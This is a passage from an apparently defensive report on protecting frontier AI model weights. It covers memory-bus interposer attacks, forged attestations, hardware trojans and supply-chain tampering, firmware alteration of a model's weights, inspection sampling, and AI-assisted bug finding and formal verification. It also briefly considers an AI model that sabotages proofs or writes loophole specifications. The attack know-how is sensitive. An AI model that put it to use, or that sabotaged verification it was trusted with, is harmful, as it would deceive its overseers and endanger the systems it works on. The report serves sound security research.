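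Intel said that attacks like WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the scope of its memory encryption, as it had stated in 2021, and that it wouldn't register them as vulnerabilities. It recommended an integrity mode on newer processors that gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Both companies also regard DDRop as outside their threat models. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption in existing processors.

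This position is defensible for ordinary cloud computing, where the cloud provider guards the building, but it isn't good enough for SL5. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list RAND's conditions for using confidential computing at SL4 and SL5, which include a requirement that the protected hardware have protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD both say their hardware doesn't stop attacks of this kind.

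### Why an insider changes the calculation

Even if a circuit board is cheap, someone has to plug it into the server. A criminal on another continent can't, but a state may be able to get somebody else to do it. RAND's experts gave a top-priority operation a more than 80 per cent chance of getting an agent hired at an ordinary company. KU Leuven lists data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes for Battering RAM, and warns that the attack leaves no trace.

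TEE.fail and DDRop require both control of the server's software and physical access to the machine. Most remote hackers and most dishonest technicians could not get both. A state can, by having one team break into the software while an employee installs the interposer. The employee may not stand out, because technicians at a large site open servers all day to replace failed parts. The rule that two people must always be present and seals on the memory slots would both make this harder.

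An attacker can also forge attestations without touching the company's servers. He can buy a server of the same type, extract its key at leisure and use it to impersonate a genuine machine. Even without stealing a key, he may be able to redirect a connection, because an attestation shows which software is running but not where it is running. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. The researchers tested seven ways of linking the two, and none stopped an attacker from redirecting a client to a compromised machine.

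A company that owns its hardware can guard against impersonation simply by keeping a list of its own processors and releasing keys only to those, as Chuang and colleagues suggest. *TEE Anchor* proposes a similar scheme in which an organisation vouches for its machines. With such a list, an attacker would have to extract a key from a listed machine inside the guarded building, so the list doesn't help against an insider who can do that.

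### A chip that doesn't trust its host

The most developed way to avoid depending on the host is *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), a research design from Huawei and ETH Zurich. It was built by changing the firmware of a Huawei AI chip, and it requires trust only in the AI chip. The model arrives encrypted, and the chip removes the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything. The chip then encrypts the results before restoring the host's access.

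The design also guards against harmful combinations of approved operations. Before the model runs, the chip checks the complete list of operations and the programs that perform them. If a compromised host has inserted an extra copying step, the list no longer matches the approved one. Someone still has to make sure the approved list is safe.

The slowdown was small, at 0.91 per cent for a model with 125 million parameters and 0.028 per cent for one with 8 billion. But the largest model tested had only 13 billion parameters, and the chip has 32 GB of memory. A 1 TB model would need at least 32 such chips, and the system would have to protect all the traffic between them. Dhar and colleagues also leave out side-channel attacks, and they assume the AI chip can be fully trusted, so their design can't help if somebody tampers with it.

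The prototype needed new firmware but no new hardware, which is encouraging. But a company can't install such firmware itself if the AI chip accepts only code signed by the manufacturer, as the SL5 draft standard requires. Nvidia or another supplier would have to adopt the design.

### Verified fused kernels

A kernel is a program that performs one operation on an AI chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Engineers can fuse many kernels into one large program, mainly to save time. Thiergart and colleagues suggest fusing them for security too. If the chip runs only a few large programs, and somebody has verified that these can't leak the weights whether run alone or in combination, the host has far fewer steps to rearrange.

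They say this would avoid the need to involve the chip's manufacturer, which seems only partly right. The chip would still have to block every other program, and on Blackwell that check depends on the host's processor. Verified fused kernels are also still only a proposal, and verifying them takes a lot of work. A service that runs the same model for months might need to do it only a few times, so the idea suits something like RAND's secure inference data center. Researchers who change their training code every day would constantly need new proofs.

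### Sealed chips and security modules

Tamper protection means a device resists being opened or altered, or detects the attempt and responds, for example by erasing its secrets. The draft calls for this across the whole area where data is unencrypted, including the computing cores and memory, but lets the company choose the mechanism.

Erasing the weights from one chip does little harm, because the company can load them again from encrypted storage. The difficulty is false alarms, each of which could interrupt a training run. At a site with 200,000 AI chips, one false alarm per chip per year would mean about 550 a day. The seal must also let heat escape from a very hot chip. Manufacturers have long sold small tamper-resistant devices, but nobody seems to have publicly demonstrated a data-centre AI chip with protection this broad.

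An attacker may not have to open the package. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reports that a researcher called Kate briefly disturbed an Nvidia chip's power supply as it started. This let her change fuses, one-time switches that Nvidia had meant to lock permanently. She wanted to unlock disabled memory on an old mining card, and the report mentions no theft of keys or weights. But the card uses the same silicon as Nvidia's A100, and the SL5 draft standard suggests keeping a chip's identity key in fuses. Kate said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had designed the circuit board for the attack, so this kind of work may no longer need a specialist.

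RAND's idea of a hardware security module specialised for machine learning would combine several of these protections. An ordinary hardware security module is a sealed device that holds encryption keys. Other computers can send it data to sign or decrypt, but the key never leaves it. A version for AI would hold the weights and output only the model's answers. It would have to store far more data, since a 1 TB model is about 31 billion times as large as a 256-bit key, and it would need the computing power of many AI chips. It would probably protect the weights better than any of the other remedies, but it is also the furthest from being a product.

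### Will the chips be ready in time?

Manufacturers can fix some flaws quickly with firmware updates. ETH Zurich told AMD about the Fabricked attack in August 2025, and AMD had updates ready when the attack became public in April 2026. Changing the circuits takes much longer. Thiergart and colleagues say only that hardware security features take "years" to develop. They add that customers have to influence a chip while the manufacturer is still planning its architecture, and they list the availability of suitable chips as an open question.

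If a company agreed on a new feature with its supplier at the end of 2026 and the work took three years, the first chips would arrive at the end of 2029. The Task Force's target is 2028 or 2029, so a company that keeps to that schedule will probably have to use chips already in design and rely on guards, sealed servers and a list of its own machines for whatever those chips can't do.

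## How can anyone know the hardware was not tampered with before it arrived?

Nobody can know for certain. An AI server passes through dozens of companies in several countries before it reaches a data centre. Inspectors can find crude changes, and many changes that affect every unit, but they would probably miss a careful change to a few units.

A chip's security functions work only if the chip matches its design. An altered chip could sign false attestations, let the host read its memory, leak an encryption key or switch off a check that blocks another attack.

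### The route of one server

A server with Nvidia's Blackwell chips takes roughly this route:

| Step | Main firms and places | What a state could do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (US), with design software from Synopsys and Cadence (US) | Recruit an engineer or corrupt the design software |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), with machines from ASML (Netherlands) | Alter the design files or the masks |
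| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Alter the control layer of a memory stack |
| Packaging | TSMC and contractors, mostly in Taiwan | Swap or add a component inside the package |
| Boards and racks | Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron (Taiwanese firms with factories in several countries) | Add a part to the board |
| Firmware | Nvidia and AMI (US), partly on management chips from ASPEED (Taiwan) | Steal a signing key or hide code in an update |
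| Shipping | Freight companies, warehouses and customs | Open the crate |

The earlier a state tampers with hardware, the more units it can reach. Factories print circuits with masks, which work like stencils, so one altered mask changes every chip printed with it. Someone in a warehouse can alter only the hardware in the crates they open, but they can use the shipping labels to target a particular buyer.

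A state doesn't need the manufacturer's cooperation to tamper with a chip. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) points out that one factory employee with access to the design files could swap a few parts of the circuit, and the factory would then produce the altered version as normal.

Firmware is easier to change than silicon. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes how the security company Eclypsium altered a model's weights through the hardware that manages a server. The altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute, but it required access to the management network and only worked with certain protections switched off. Someone who altered the management firmware before delivery might already have that access and have those protections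 disabled.

Manufacturers can also lose track of what they ship. In November 2026, the Taiwanese company Gigabyte confirmed that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai was one it had delivered to a Malaysian customer a year earlier. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte traced the rack by its serial numbers and had signed agreements barring resale to restricted destinations. Serial numbers don't show who has opened a rack, however. Diverted racks give Chinese intelligence a chance to practise tampering with the hardware that American companies use.

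The building's own equipment is another weak point. IAPS warns that AI data centres depend on some components from China. According to a 2025 report quoted in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, China controls most production of generators, transformers and other critical parts. The weights never pass through an electrical transformer, but its maker could sabotage it, or delay a replacement if someone else sabotaged it.

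### What states have done

States have tampered with equipment in transit, owned the supplier, and posed as one.

An internal US National Security Agency document, published by journalists in 2014, describes the first method. Agency staff intercepted shipments of network equipment, installed hidden transmitters and sent the repacked boxes on to the customers. A photograph showed them opening a box from Cisco, an American manufacturer. The document says that one implant contacted the agency only after several months, so a short trial period after delivery might not have revealed it.

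Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. In 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its products so they could read customers' messages. Customers had chosen Crypto AG partly because Switzerland was neutral.

In September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah exploded, killing about a dozen people and wounding more than 2,700. Israel had hidden explosives in the pagers' batteries and supplied the pagers through front companies, and its prime minister later acknowledged the operation. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport scanners and found nothing suspicious.

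In 2018, Bloomberg claimed that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to circuit boards made by Supermicro, an American server maker, and that the boards had reached nearly 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it, and the American and British governments said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. Bloomberg stood by its report, but nobody has publicly produced one of the boards, so the report doesn't belong with the cases above. The attack is technically possible, but the story supports little beyond that.

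None of the confirmed cases involved a circuit hidden inside an advanced chip, which would be harder than any of the methods used. A state may not need to try this if it can own the supplier or open shipments in transit.

### The Pentagon's trusted factories

The US military has been working on this problem for over 20 years. According to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025), the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, called in 2003 for a strategy to secure chips for weapons and intelligence systems. The Trusted Foundry Program followed in 2004. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The Pentagon and the National Security Agency contracted with IBM, the only US-based company that could make the advanced chips they needed.

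The programme established trust by vetting people and processes. From 2006 the Pentagon also accredited suppliers of older technology, whose sites and staff needed security clearances. By August 2014, 64 suppliers were accredited, but only IBM offered the leading-edge chips the Pentagon wanted.

IBM then sold its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned company based in the US. The government's committee on foreign investment approved the purchase, according to a 2015 U.S. House of Representatives hearing. Mak (2015), in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, told Congress what its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had found. GAO reported that the Pentagon had planned for spying and malicious circuits but not for losing its only advanced supplier, and that there was no near-term alternative.

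GlobalFoundries kept the work, and I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract* describes the latest agreement as the third ten-year contract in a row. But in 2018 the company stopped developing its 7-nanometre process (smaller numbers mean denser, more advanced chips). Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis In DoD's Trusted Foundry Program* quotes an industry and government working group that had already warned that the lack of accredited advanced foundries could "precipitate a crisis". Semiconductor Engineering reported that the military's secure American capacity ended at 14 nanometres. TSMC makes Blackwell chips on a 4-nanometre process, which is several generations ahead.

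The Pentagon has therefore been looking for ways to use factories it doesn't trust. *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) describes work on technologies that would make any foundry safe for classified chips. The Pentagon hoped to use several leading-edge factories by 2019. Its current approach, Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance, collects evidence about a chip throughout commercial production instead of relying on the factory's accreditation. Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023) reports that a panel of 27 experts reviewed the approach and still kept Trusted Foundry as one of its three main strategies. In 2024 the National Academies found that the Pentagon lacked a comprehensive approach.

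An AI company that buys hundreds of thousands of GPUs can ask Nvidia for extra checks and expect an answer. The Pentagon has less leverage because it buys so few chips that some leading manufacturers avoid its business. But the AI company has hardly any more choice of factory than the Pentagon. Only TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips in large numbers, and the nearest alternatives are Samsung and Intel, so the company can't credibly threaten to leave if TSMC refuses its requests. It also can't grant security clearances to factory staff.

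### What can inspectors see?

Inspectors can photograph and X-ray a circuit board and compare it with a board they trust. This should reveal an extra chip of the kind Bloomberg described, but not a change inside a chip, where the parts are thousands of times smaller than the width of a hair. According to Dorschel and colleagues, X-ray methods either need a particle accelerator or show too little detail. The realistic alternative destroys the chip, because inspectors have to grind or etch it away to photograph it with an electron microscope.

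In 2023, Puschner and colleagues tested this on four chips, made on processes from 90 to 28 nanometres. They compared images of the chips with design files in which they had made 40 small changes to imitate tampering at the factory. They found 37 of the changes, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. They also had about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, the small standard blocks that make up a circuit.

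Better microscopes would not have solved the problem entirely. When Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the images with a better method, they missed none of the changes and had fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But on every chip they also found pairs of cells that look the same and do different things. For example, one cell may pass a signal on unchanged while the other swaps its 1s and 0s. The 2023 test mostly did not use such pairs. Dorschel and colleagues used them to design a backdoor that would not show up in the microscope images and that gives an ordinary program extra privileges on a small processor.

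Chip designers could avoid these pairs at little cost, and it seems well worth asking Nvidia to do so. Avoiding them wouldn't stop an attacker who changes the doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that such a change could weaken a random number generator based on Intel's design, so that its keys had 32 unpredictable bits instead of 128, while the chip still passed its built-in test. A thief could try all 4.3 billion possible keys on an ordinary computer.

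Special imaging can reveal doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly over a whole chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that, even with normal imaging, a good picture of the contact layer costs 16 times as much as one of a metal layer.

AI chips are also much bigger than the test chips. If an AI chip has 5 billion cells and false alarms are as common as in the 2023 test, inspectors would have about 1.7 million false alarms to check. At a minute each, that would take one person about 14 working years. The inspectors would also need the design files, which Nvidia doesn't give its customers.

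Other tests leave the chip intact. Inspectors feed it inputs and compare its answers, power use or timing with those of a "golden" chip that they know is clean. *ATTRITION* (2022) lists methods of this kind that reportedly find between 79 and 97 per cent of hidden circuits, but criticises their makers for testing them against unrealistic attackers. The makers also tested them on circuits much smaller than those in an AI chip. If every chip comes from the same factory, inspectors may have no golden chip.

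### Finding ten among 100,000

A company can destroy only a small sample of its chips to inspect them. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) warns that an attacker at the factory could exploit this by using a separate mask for a small part of the batch.

Suppose an attacker alters 10 of 100,000 GPUs and the company inspects 1,000, chosen at random. Each altered GPU has a 99 per cent chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all ten are left out is about 0.99^10, or 90.4 per cent. The company therefore has a 9.6 per cent chance of finding at least one, assuming its inspectors recognise every altered GPU in the sample. If they recognise half, the chance is 4.9 per cent.

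| Altered units in 100,000 | Chance of finding at least one in 1,000 | Chance of finding at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten altered GPUs, the company would have to inspect about 26,000. If inspection destroys them and each costs $30,000, the company would lose nearly $800 million in hardware. Sampling works well against an altered mask that affects the whole batch, but poorly against a few altered units.

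The company can X-ray every board, because X-raying needn't damage them. At ten minutes each, 100,000 boards would take about eight people one year. That is affordable, and it checks for the kind of tampering that is easiest to do in transit.

The company can also make it harder for an attacker to target the weight enclave. If it picks the enclave's 5,000 GPUs at random after delivery, there is a 60 per cent chance that it picks none of the ten altered ones. An attacker who could read the enclave's address on the crates would get all ten into it.

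The SL5 draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, requires companies to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, in addition to physical inspection. The tests check whether a chip keeps the host out of its memory, produces valid attestations and rejects unsigned code. They are good at catching features that don't work as advertised, but a chip with a hidden circuit that waits for a secret signal would pass all three.

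### Who counts as a reliable supplier?

Thiergart and colleagues set looser requirements than RAND's SL5 benchmark, which allows only in-house or extremely reliable sources. Under their draft, a company keeps an inventory of its suppliers, assesses them continuously, buys from lists of qualified manufacturers and passes its requirements down to its suppliers' own suppliers. Chip makers must protect against tampering during design and manufacture, and outside developers with access to critical parts must be screened. Most of this is closer to RAND's SL3, which requires suppliers with access to sensitive material to be as secure as the company itself.

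A company could at least follow the weaker rule. No AI company can build a leading-edge chip factory, and Crypto AG's customers would have called their supplier extremely reliable. But the draft's rules depend heavily on what suppliers disclose, and a supplier may not know that a state has recruited one of its engineers.

The draft also asks for several suppliers of critical parts where feasible. This protects against shortages but can make theft easier. Suppose each of two suppliers independently has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised. If each supplies one of two encryptors used in series, an attacker has to compromise both, and the chance of that is 1 per cent. If each supplies GPUs that hold a full copy of the weights, the attacker needs only one, and the chance is 19 per cent. For chips that handle the weights, one well-examined supplier may be safer than two.

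Making more chips in America would shorten the supply route but not secure all of it. Congress provided $39 billion in 2022 for building and modernising chip factories, and in August 2025 the government agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. GAO reported in 2026 that the Commerce Department had cancelled or paused awards from its advanced packaging programme. American officials can inspect a factory in America more easily, but foreign intelligence services can still recruit people who work there.

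Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the Commerce Department track components from the factory to the data centre and look for points on the shipping routes where someone could tamper with them. This would help most against interception of shipments, the attack with the clearest precedent.

RAND's stricter rule may still be practical for small parts. The device that limits an enclave's outgoing data to a few thousand bits per second doesn't need a 4-nanometre chip. A company could design it in-house, keep it simple enough to verify, and have it made on an old process whose circuits inspectors can image more reliably. Thiergart and colleagues allow for custom development of critical parts. They also say a Trusted Foundry could make some components if the government cooperated, since private companies can't otherwise use the programme. A trustworthy limiter would restrict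 what an altered GPU could send over the network, but it wouldn't stop the GPU from leaking a key by radio.

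## How much software has to be trusted, and can it be made small enough?

A chip that nobody has tampered with still runs whatever software the company loads onto it. On an ordinary AI cluster, that software comes from tens of millions of lines of code, and a flaw in almost any layer could expose the weights. Engineers can make a few critical pieces small enough to verify. A facility that only serves a finished model may not need much more than those pieces, but nobody has shown how to make the software needed for research that small.

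### From a command to the weights

Suppose a researcher asks a cluster to run a test on a model. A scheduler picks servers with free chips. On each server, the operating system, usually Linux, starts the job inside a container, which separates it from other jobs. The job calls a framework such as PyTorch, a library of ready-made parts for neural networks. A compiler turns the instructions into code for the AI chip, and a driver passes that code to the chip, which runs its own firmware.

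Each server also has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the server or change its firmware remotely. NIST warns that malicious firmware at this level can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk.

All of these layers have had serious flaws recently. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports the flaws in this table that are dated 2026.

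| Layer | Job | A recent flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler (Slurm) | Assigns jobs to servers | A mid-level account could turn a user into an administrator (2025) |
| Operating system (Linux) | Shares out memory and processor time | Over 100 bugs in one safety check (2026) |
| Container software (Nvidia) | Separates jobs | A malicious container could take over the server (2025) |
| Framework (PyTorch) | Builds and runs the model | A model file could run an attacker's code even in the "safe" loading mode (2025) |
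| Compiler (Rust) | Turns source code into machine code | Several dozen gaps in its safety rules (2026) |
| GPU driver and firmware (AMD and others) | Pass work to the chip | One program could read data another had left behind (2024) |
| Management controller (AMI) | Remote control of the server | An attacker could skip the login (2025) |
| Root-of-trust firmware (Caliptra) | Vouches for the chip's other firmware | An update could install unverified firmware (2026) |

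Linux passed 40 million lines of code in early 2025. Any one server runs only a fraction of them, because much of the code is drivers for hardware it doesn't have, but its management controller often runs a second copy of Linux. Nevo writes that leading AI labs can have up to billions of lines of code. He cites an article about Google's entire code repository, most of which has nothing to do with AI, so the figure is a poor guide to how much code runs near the weights. Outsiders can't measure some of the layers, because Nvidia publishes the source code of its kernel driver but not of most of the software above it.

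### Why patching is not enough

A vendor can't patch a zero-day until somebody reports it. Suppose an attacker has 50 zero-days, any one of which would get him to the weights, and the defenders have an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each one. On average, he keeps five. The chance that he keeps none is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. If the defenders' chance of finding each flaw is 99 per cent, the chance that he keeps none rises to 61 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, they need a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each flaw.

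Real defenders are worse off than this, because every new version of the software adds new flaws. A published patch also shows attackers where the old flaw was, and an isolated network gets the patch late because it has to go through a staging area and testing first.

### What changed in 2026

Searching for flaws used to depend on scarce specialists. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of finding and exploiting flaws. The Forum also argues that the gains fit the long-term trend, so defenders should have expected them and should expect more.

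Anthropic's tests give a better idea of how well the models find bugs. The researchers took 21 old logic bugs, cases where software breaks a rule it is meant to follow, from four open-source projects. They gave each model the unpatched source code without saying what was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Mythos 5.2 found 15.

Some of that improvement may come from memory. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing any code, Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten disclosed by the end of 2024. On the nine bugs that no model recalled, the scores were zero, one and five. That is still a steep rise, but five out of nine is far below 99 per cent. More searches with other methods would find more bugs, though presumably not all of them.

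The same tests contain the best evidence that AI could favour defenders. When Mythos 5 reviewed the code, it found 11 of the 21 bugs if it had to guess the rule, and 20 if the researchers told it the rule. When it instead argued informally that the code was correct and looked for gaps in the argument, knowing the rule raised its count from eight to all 21. Defenders who write their own software can state its rules, while attackers usually have to guess them.

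Defenders also caught some important flaws in time. The Caliptra project, which develops an open design for the root of trust in data-centre chips, had fixed its firmware before Anthropic published. The benchmark runs found another 316 bugs in older versions of the four projects, 127 of them apparently new to the maintainers. But a state with a similar model could have found any of these flaws first and would have had no reason to report them.

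RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) accepts that AI is speeding up attackers and proposes meetings, in cycles of four to six weeks, to turn the findings of programmes such as Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak into guidance for operators. Attackers don't have to wait for that guidance. They only need to find a flaw, whereas defenders also have to fix it, test the fix and install it on every server. AI therefore probably favours defenders when the program is small, stable and written by them, but favours attackers when it is large and changes every week.

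### Taking code away

The easiest way to remove a flaw is to remove the feature that contains it. The 100 or so Linux bugs in the table are in the code that checks eBPF programs, small programs that administrators load into the core of the operating system, often for monitoring. A company can eliminate all of these bugs by building Linux without eBPF, but it would then need another way to monitor its servers.

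A program that serves only one model can be made much smaller. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's llama2.c runs models of Llama 2's design in about 700 lines of C. It works on an ordinary processor and is far too slow for a frontier model, but it shows how little code the arithmetic needs. Most of the other code in the usual stack adds speed, spreads the work over many chips, or supports thousands of uses that a single model doesn't have. A serving program for a frontier model would need some of the code for speed. At a guess, it might come to tens of thousands of lines, which is still a tiny fraction of the usual stack.

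Isolating the GPU driver doesn't protect the weights unless the chip itself can block the driver's access to them. An operating system can confine a driver to its own area of memory, so that a flaw in the driver doesn't endanger the rest of the server. But a GPU driver's job includes loading data into the GPU's memory, where the weights are, so a flaw could still expose them.

### Rewriting in a safer language

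Much of this software is in C or C++, languages in which a simple mistake lets a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch. Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70 per cent of the flaws it fixed each year were of this kind. Rust, a newer language, prevents most such flaws at compile time. Rewriting millions of lines by hand would take too long, so in 2024 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced TRACTOR, a programme to translate C into Rust automatically. Nevo wants DARPA to extend TRACTOR, and to develop ways of replacing a program's insecure dependencies with verified ones without changing what the program does.

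A complete translation would remove a large share of today's flaws, but not all of them. Caliptra's developers already write its firmware in Rust, and the flaw Anthropic found in it was a logic error. The Rust compiler can also be wrong. According to Help Net Security, it accepted a program that used memory after freeing it, even though the program was written entirely in the supposedly safe part of Rust.

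### seL4

Formal verification can also rule out mistakes in logic. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the smallest possible core of an operating system. It allocates memory and processor time and passes messages between programs, while drivers, file systems and networking run as separate programs on top.

Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia described the proof in 2009. The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, the language closest to machine code. Designing and writing it took about two person-years, and the proof took about 20. Of those 20, 11 were specific to seL4, and the rest went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, more than 20 for every line of C.

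The team first wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do, then a detailed design, then the C code. They proved that the design does only what the specification allows, and that the code does only what the design allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, the code therefore can't crash, overrun its memory or get stuck in an endless loop. While working on the proof, they found 144 defects in the C code, whereas earlier testing and use had found 16.

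The 2009 proof of the kernel depended on the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware being correct. Later proofs removed the compiler from that list for some processors, and showed that the kernel keeps programs from reading or changing each other's data. The confidentiality proof still doesn't cover timing, so two programs might signal to each other by how long they take. The proofs also don't cover the programs that run on the kernel.

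DARPA tried this approach on a helicopter whose verified software included seL4. According to Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity*, expert hackers with direct, privileged access to the software repeatedly failed to gain unauthorised control. This is impressive because people with such access nearly always succeed, but a hired team is far weaker than a top-priority state operation.

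At 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, one person verifies about 800 lines a year. The device that limits outgoing data from a weight enclave might need 5,000 lines, which would take a little over six person-years to verify. All of Linux would take about 50,000 person-years, and probably more, because the parts of a large program affect each other in more ways. A company could therefore use this method to verify the limiter, but not the software stack behind it. Verifying the limiter alone would still be very useful, because the limiter is the draft standard's last defence against bulk theft over the network.

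### Have AI-written proofs changed the cost?

RAND has studied whether mathematical methods could "meaningfully secure" the infrastructure that AI runs on, in the words of Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). The answer depends heavily on whether proofs still take as much work as they did for seL4, and the evidence from autumn 2026 suggests they don't.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with the verification company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of inputs to see whether it fails. Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications, then proved that 239 entry points wouldn't fail under the stated conditions, whatever the input. A separate program,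 Rocq, checked the proofs. They total 180 million lines, or about 750,000 per entry point (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

Nobody will read all 180 million lines, or need to if the checker is right. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean, a similar checker, has had bugs, but its users have several versions of its core, written in different programming languages and unlikely to share the same bug. The trusted computing base therefore includes the checker but not the AI that wrote the proof, because a sound checker would reject a false proof even if the model were trying to sabotage the work.

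The proofs also found bugs that testing had missed for years. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes one in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. According to the same report, the work covers only programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V processors, in a simplified model of Linux. AI software does thousands of things at once, on GPUs whose inner workings the manufacturer keeps partly secret.

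The clearest cost comparison is for the protocol of the messaging app Signal. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified it in half a day for under $500, when a similar job had taken three specialists five months. If a specialist costs $15,000 a month, that is a saving of more than 99 per cent. The AI may have benefited from the earlier proof, and a protocol is much smaller than an operating system. But if proofs in general became a hundred times cheaper, verifying all of Linux would cost the equivalent of about 500 person-years, which a few rich companies could afford between them.

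Anyone verifying this software would still have to decide what to prove. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Claude recently turned the proof of the theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. That theorem fits on one line and everyone agrees what it means, but nobody has a one-line statement of what PyTorch should do. Metz's *Cyber Defence* likewise says that somebody has to specify how software should behave, and that designers can't foresee everything that happens once people use it.

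Klein, who led the seL4 proof, and June Andronick now run the verification company Proofcraft. They warn that specifications written by AI may give developers false confidence. The danger is greater when the AI itself is suspect, because a saboteur that can't fake a proof can still write a specification with a loophole. Most of Anthropic's properties also concern failures such as writing outside permitted memory. RAND's example program, which returns a single weight on request, could pass every test for such failures.

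A good specification is worth the trouble because, as *subversion resistance for free from formal verification* argues, a proof can block methods of subversion that nobody has thought of. For the weights, a useful specification might define only which data may cross which boundary. It would be far shorter than a description of everything the software does, and people could write and check it themselves.

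### The XZ backdoor

All of this assumes that the company runs the code it thinks it runs. Most AI software contains packages maintained by strangers, and an attacker can become one of the maintainers.

In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending improvements to XZ Utils, a compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. The overworked maintainer gradually gave Jia Tan more control. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor. Jia Tan had hidden the harmful code in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release package but not in the public source code, where reviewers would look. On some systems the backdoor reached the program that handles remote logins and let anyone with a certain secret key run commands without a password.

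Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking half a second longer than they should, and traced the delay to XZ. He raised the alarm about five weeks after the release, before the backdoor had reached the versions of Linux that most servers run. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan, but many researchers suspect a state because of the patience and skill involved. A state could easily afford two years of part-time work.

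An air gap would have stopped the attacker from logging in, but not from planting a backdoor that acts by itself. Signing approved software wouldn't have helped, because the company would have tested the compression tool, seen that it worked and signed it. Building every package from public source code and comparing the result with the release would have exposed the missing script. NIST cites a cruder attack on AI software. In December 2022, attackers uploaded a fake version of torchtriton, a package that PyTorch uses. People who installed that week's test version of PyTorch got the fake package, which copied files from their computers.

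Another defence is to delay installing new releases. A company that waited six months before installing any release would have escaped both attacks. But it would also have run software with known flaws in the meantime, while attackers could use AI models to turn each published patch into an exploit. The fewer packages a company uses, the less this trade-off matters.

### Why researchers can't freeze their software

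A facility that only serves a finished model, like RAND's secure inference data center, can strip down its software, verify the critical parts and then stop changing it. Nevo likewise suggests that the first pilot sites should run models but not train them from scratch.

Research requires changing the software. A new training method may need new code for the chips, a new version of the framework and a new way for servers to exchange data, all in the same week. It is hard to keep proofs up to date with such changes. When Klein's team added one feature to seL4, less than 5 per cent of the code, repairing the proof took about a person-year. Apple has verified an encryption library but, according to Inc. Russia, has to be conservative about updating it because the audits take so long. A proof can fail even if nobody changes the code. Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*,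 describes a program he had verified seven years earlier that no longer passed with the newest version of the proving tool. Ochem, who works for a company that sells such tools, gave the repair to an AI agent because he didn't have the days it would take.

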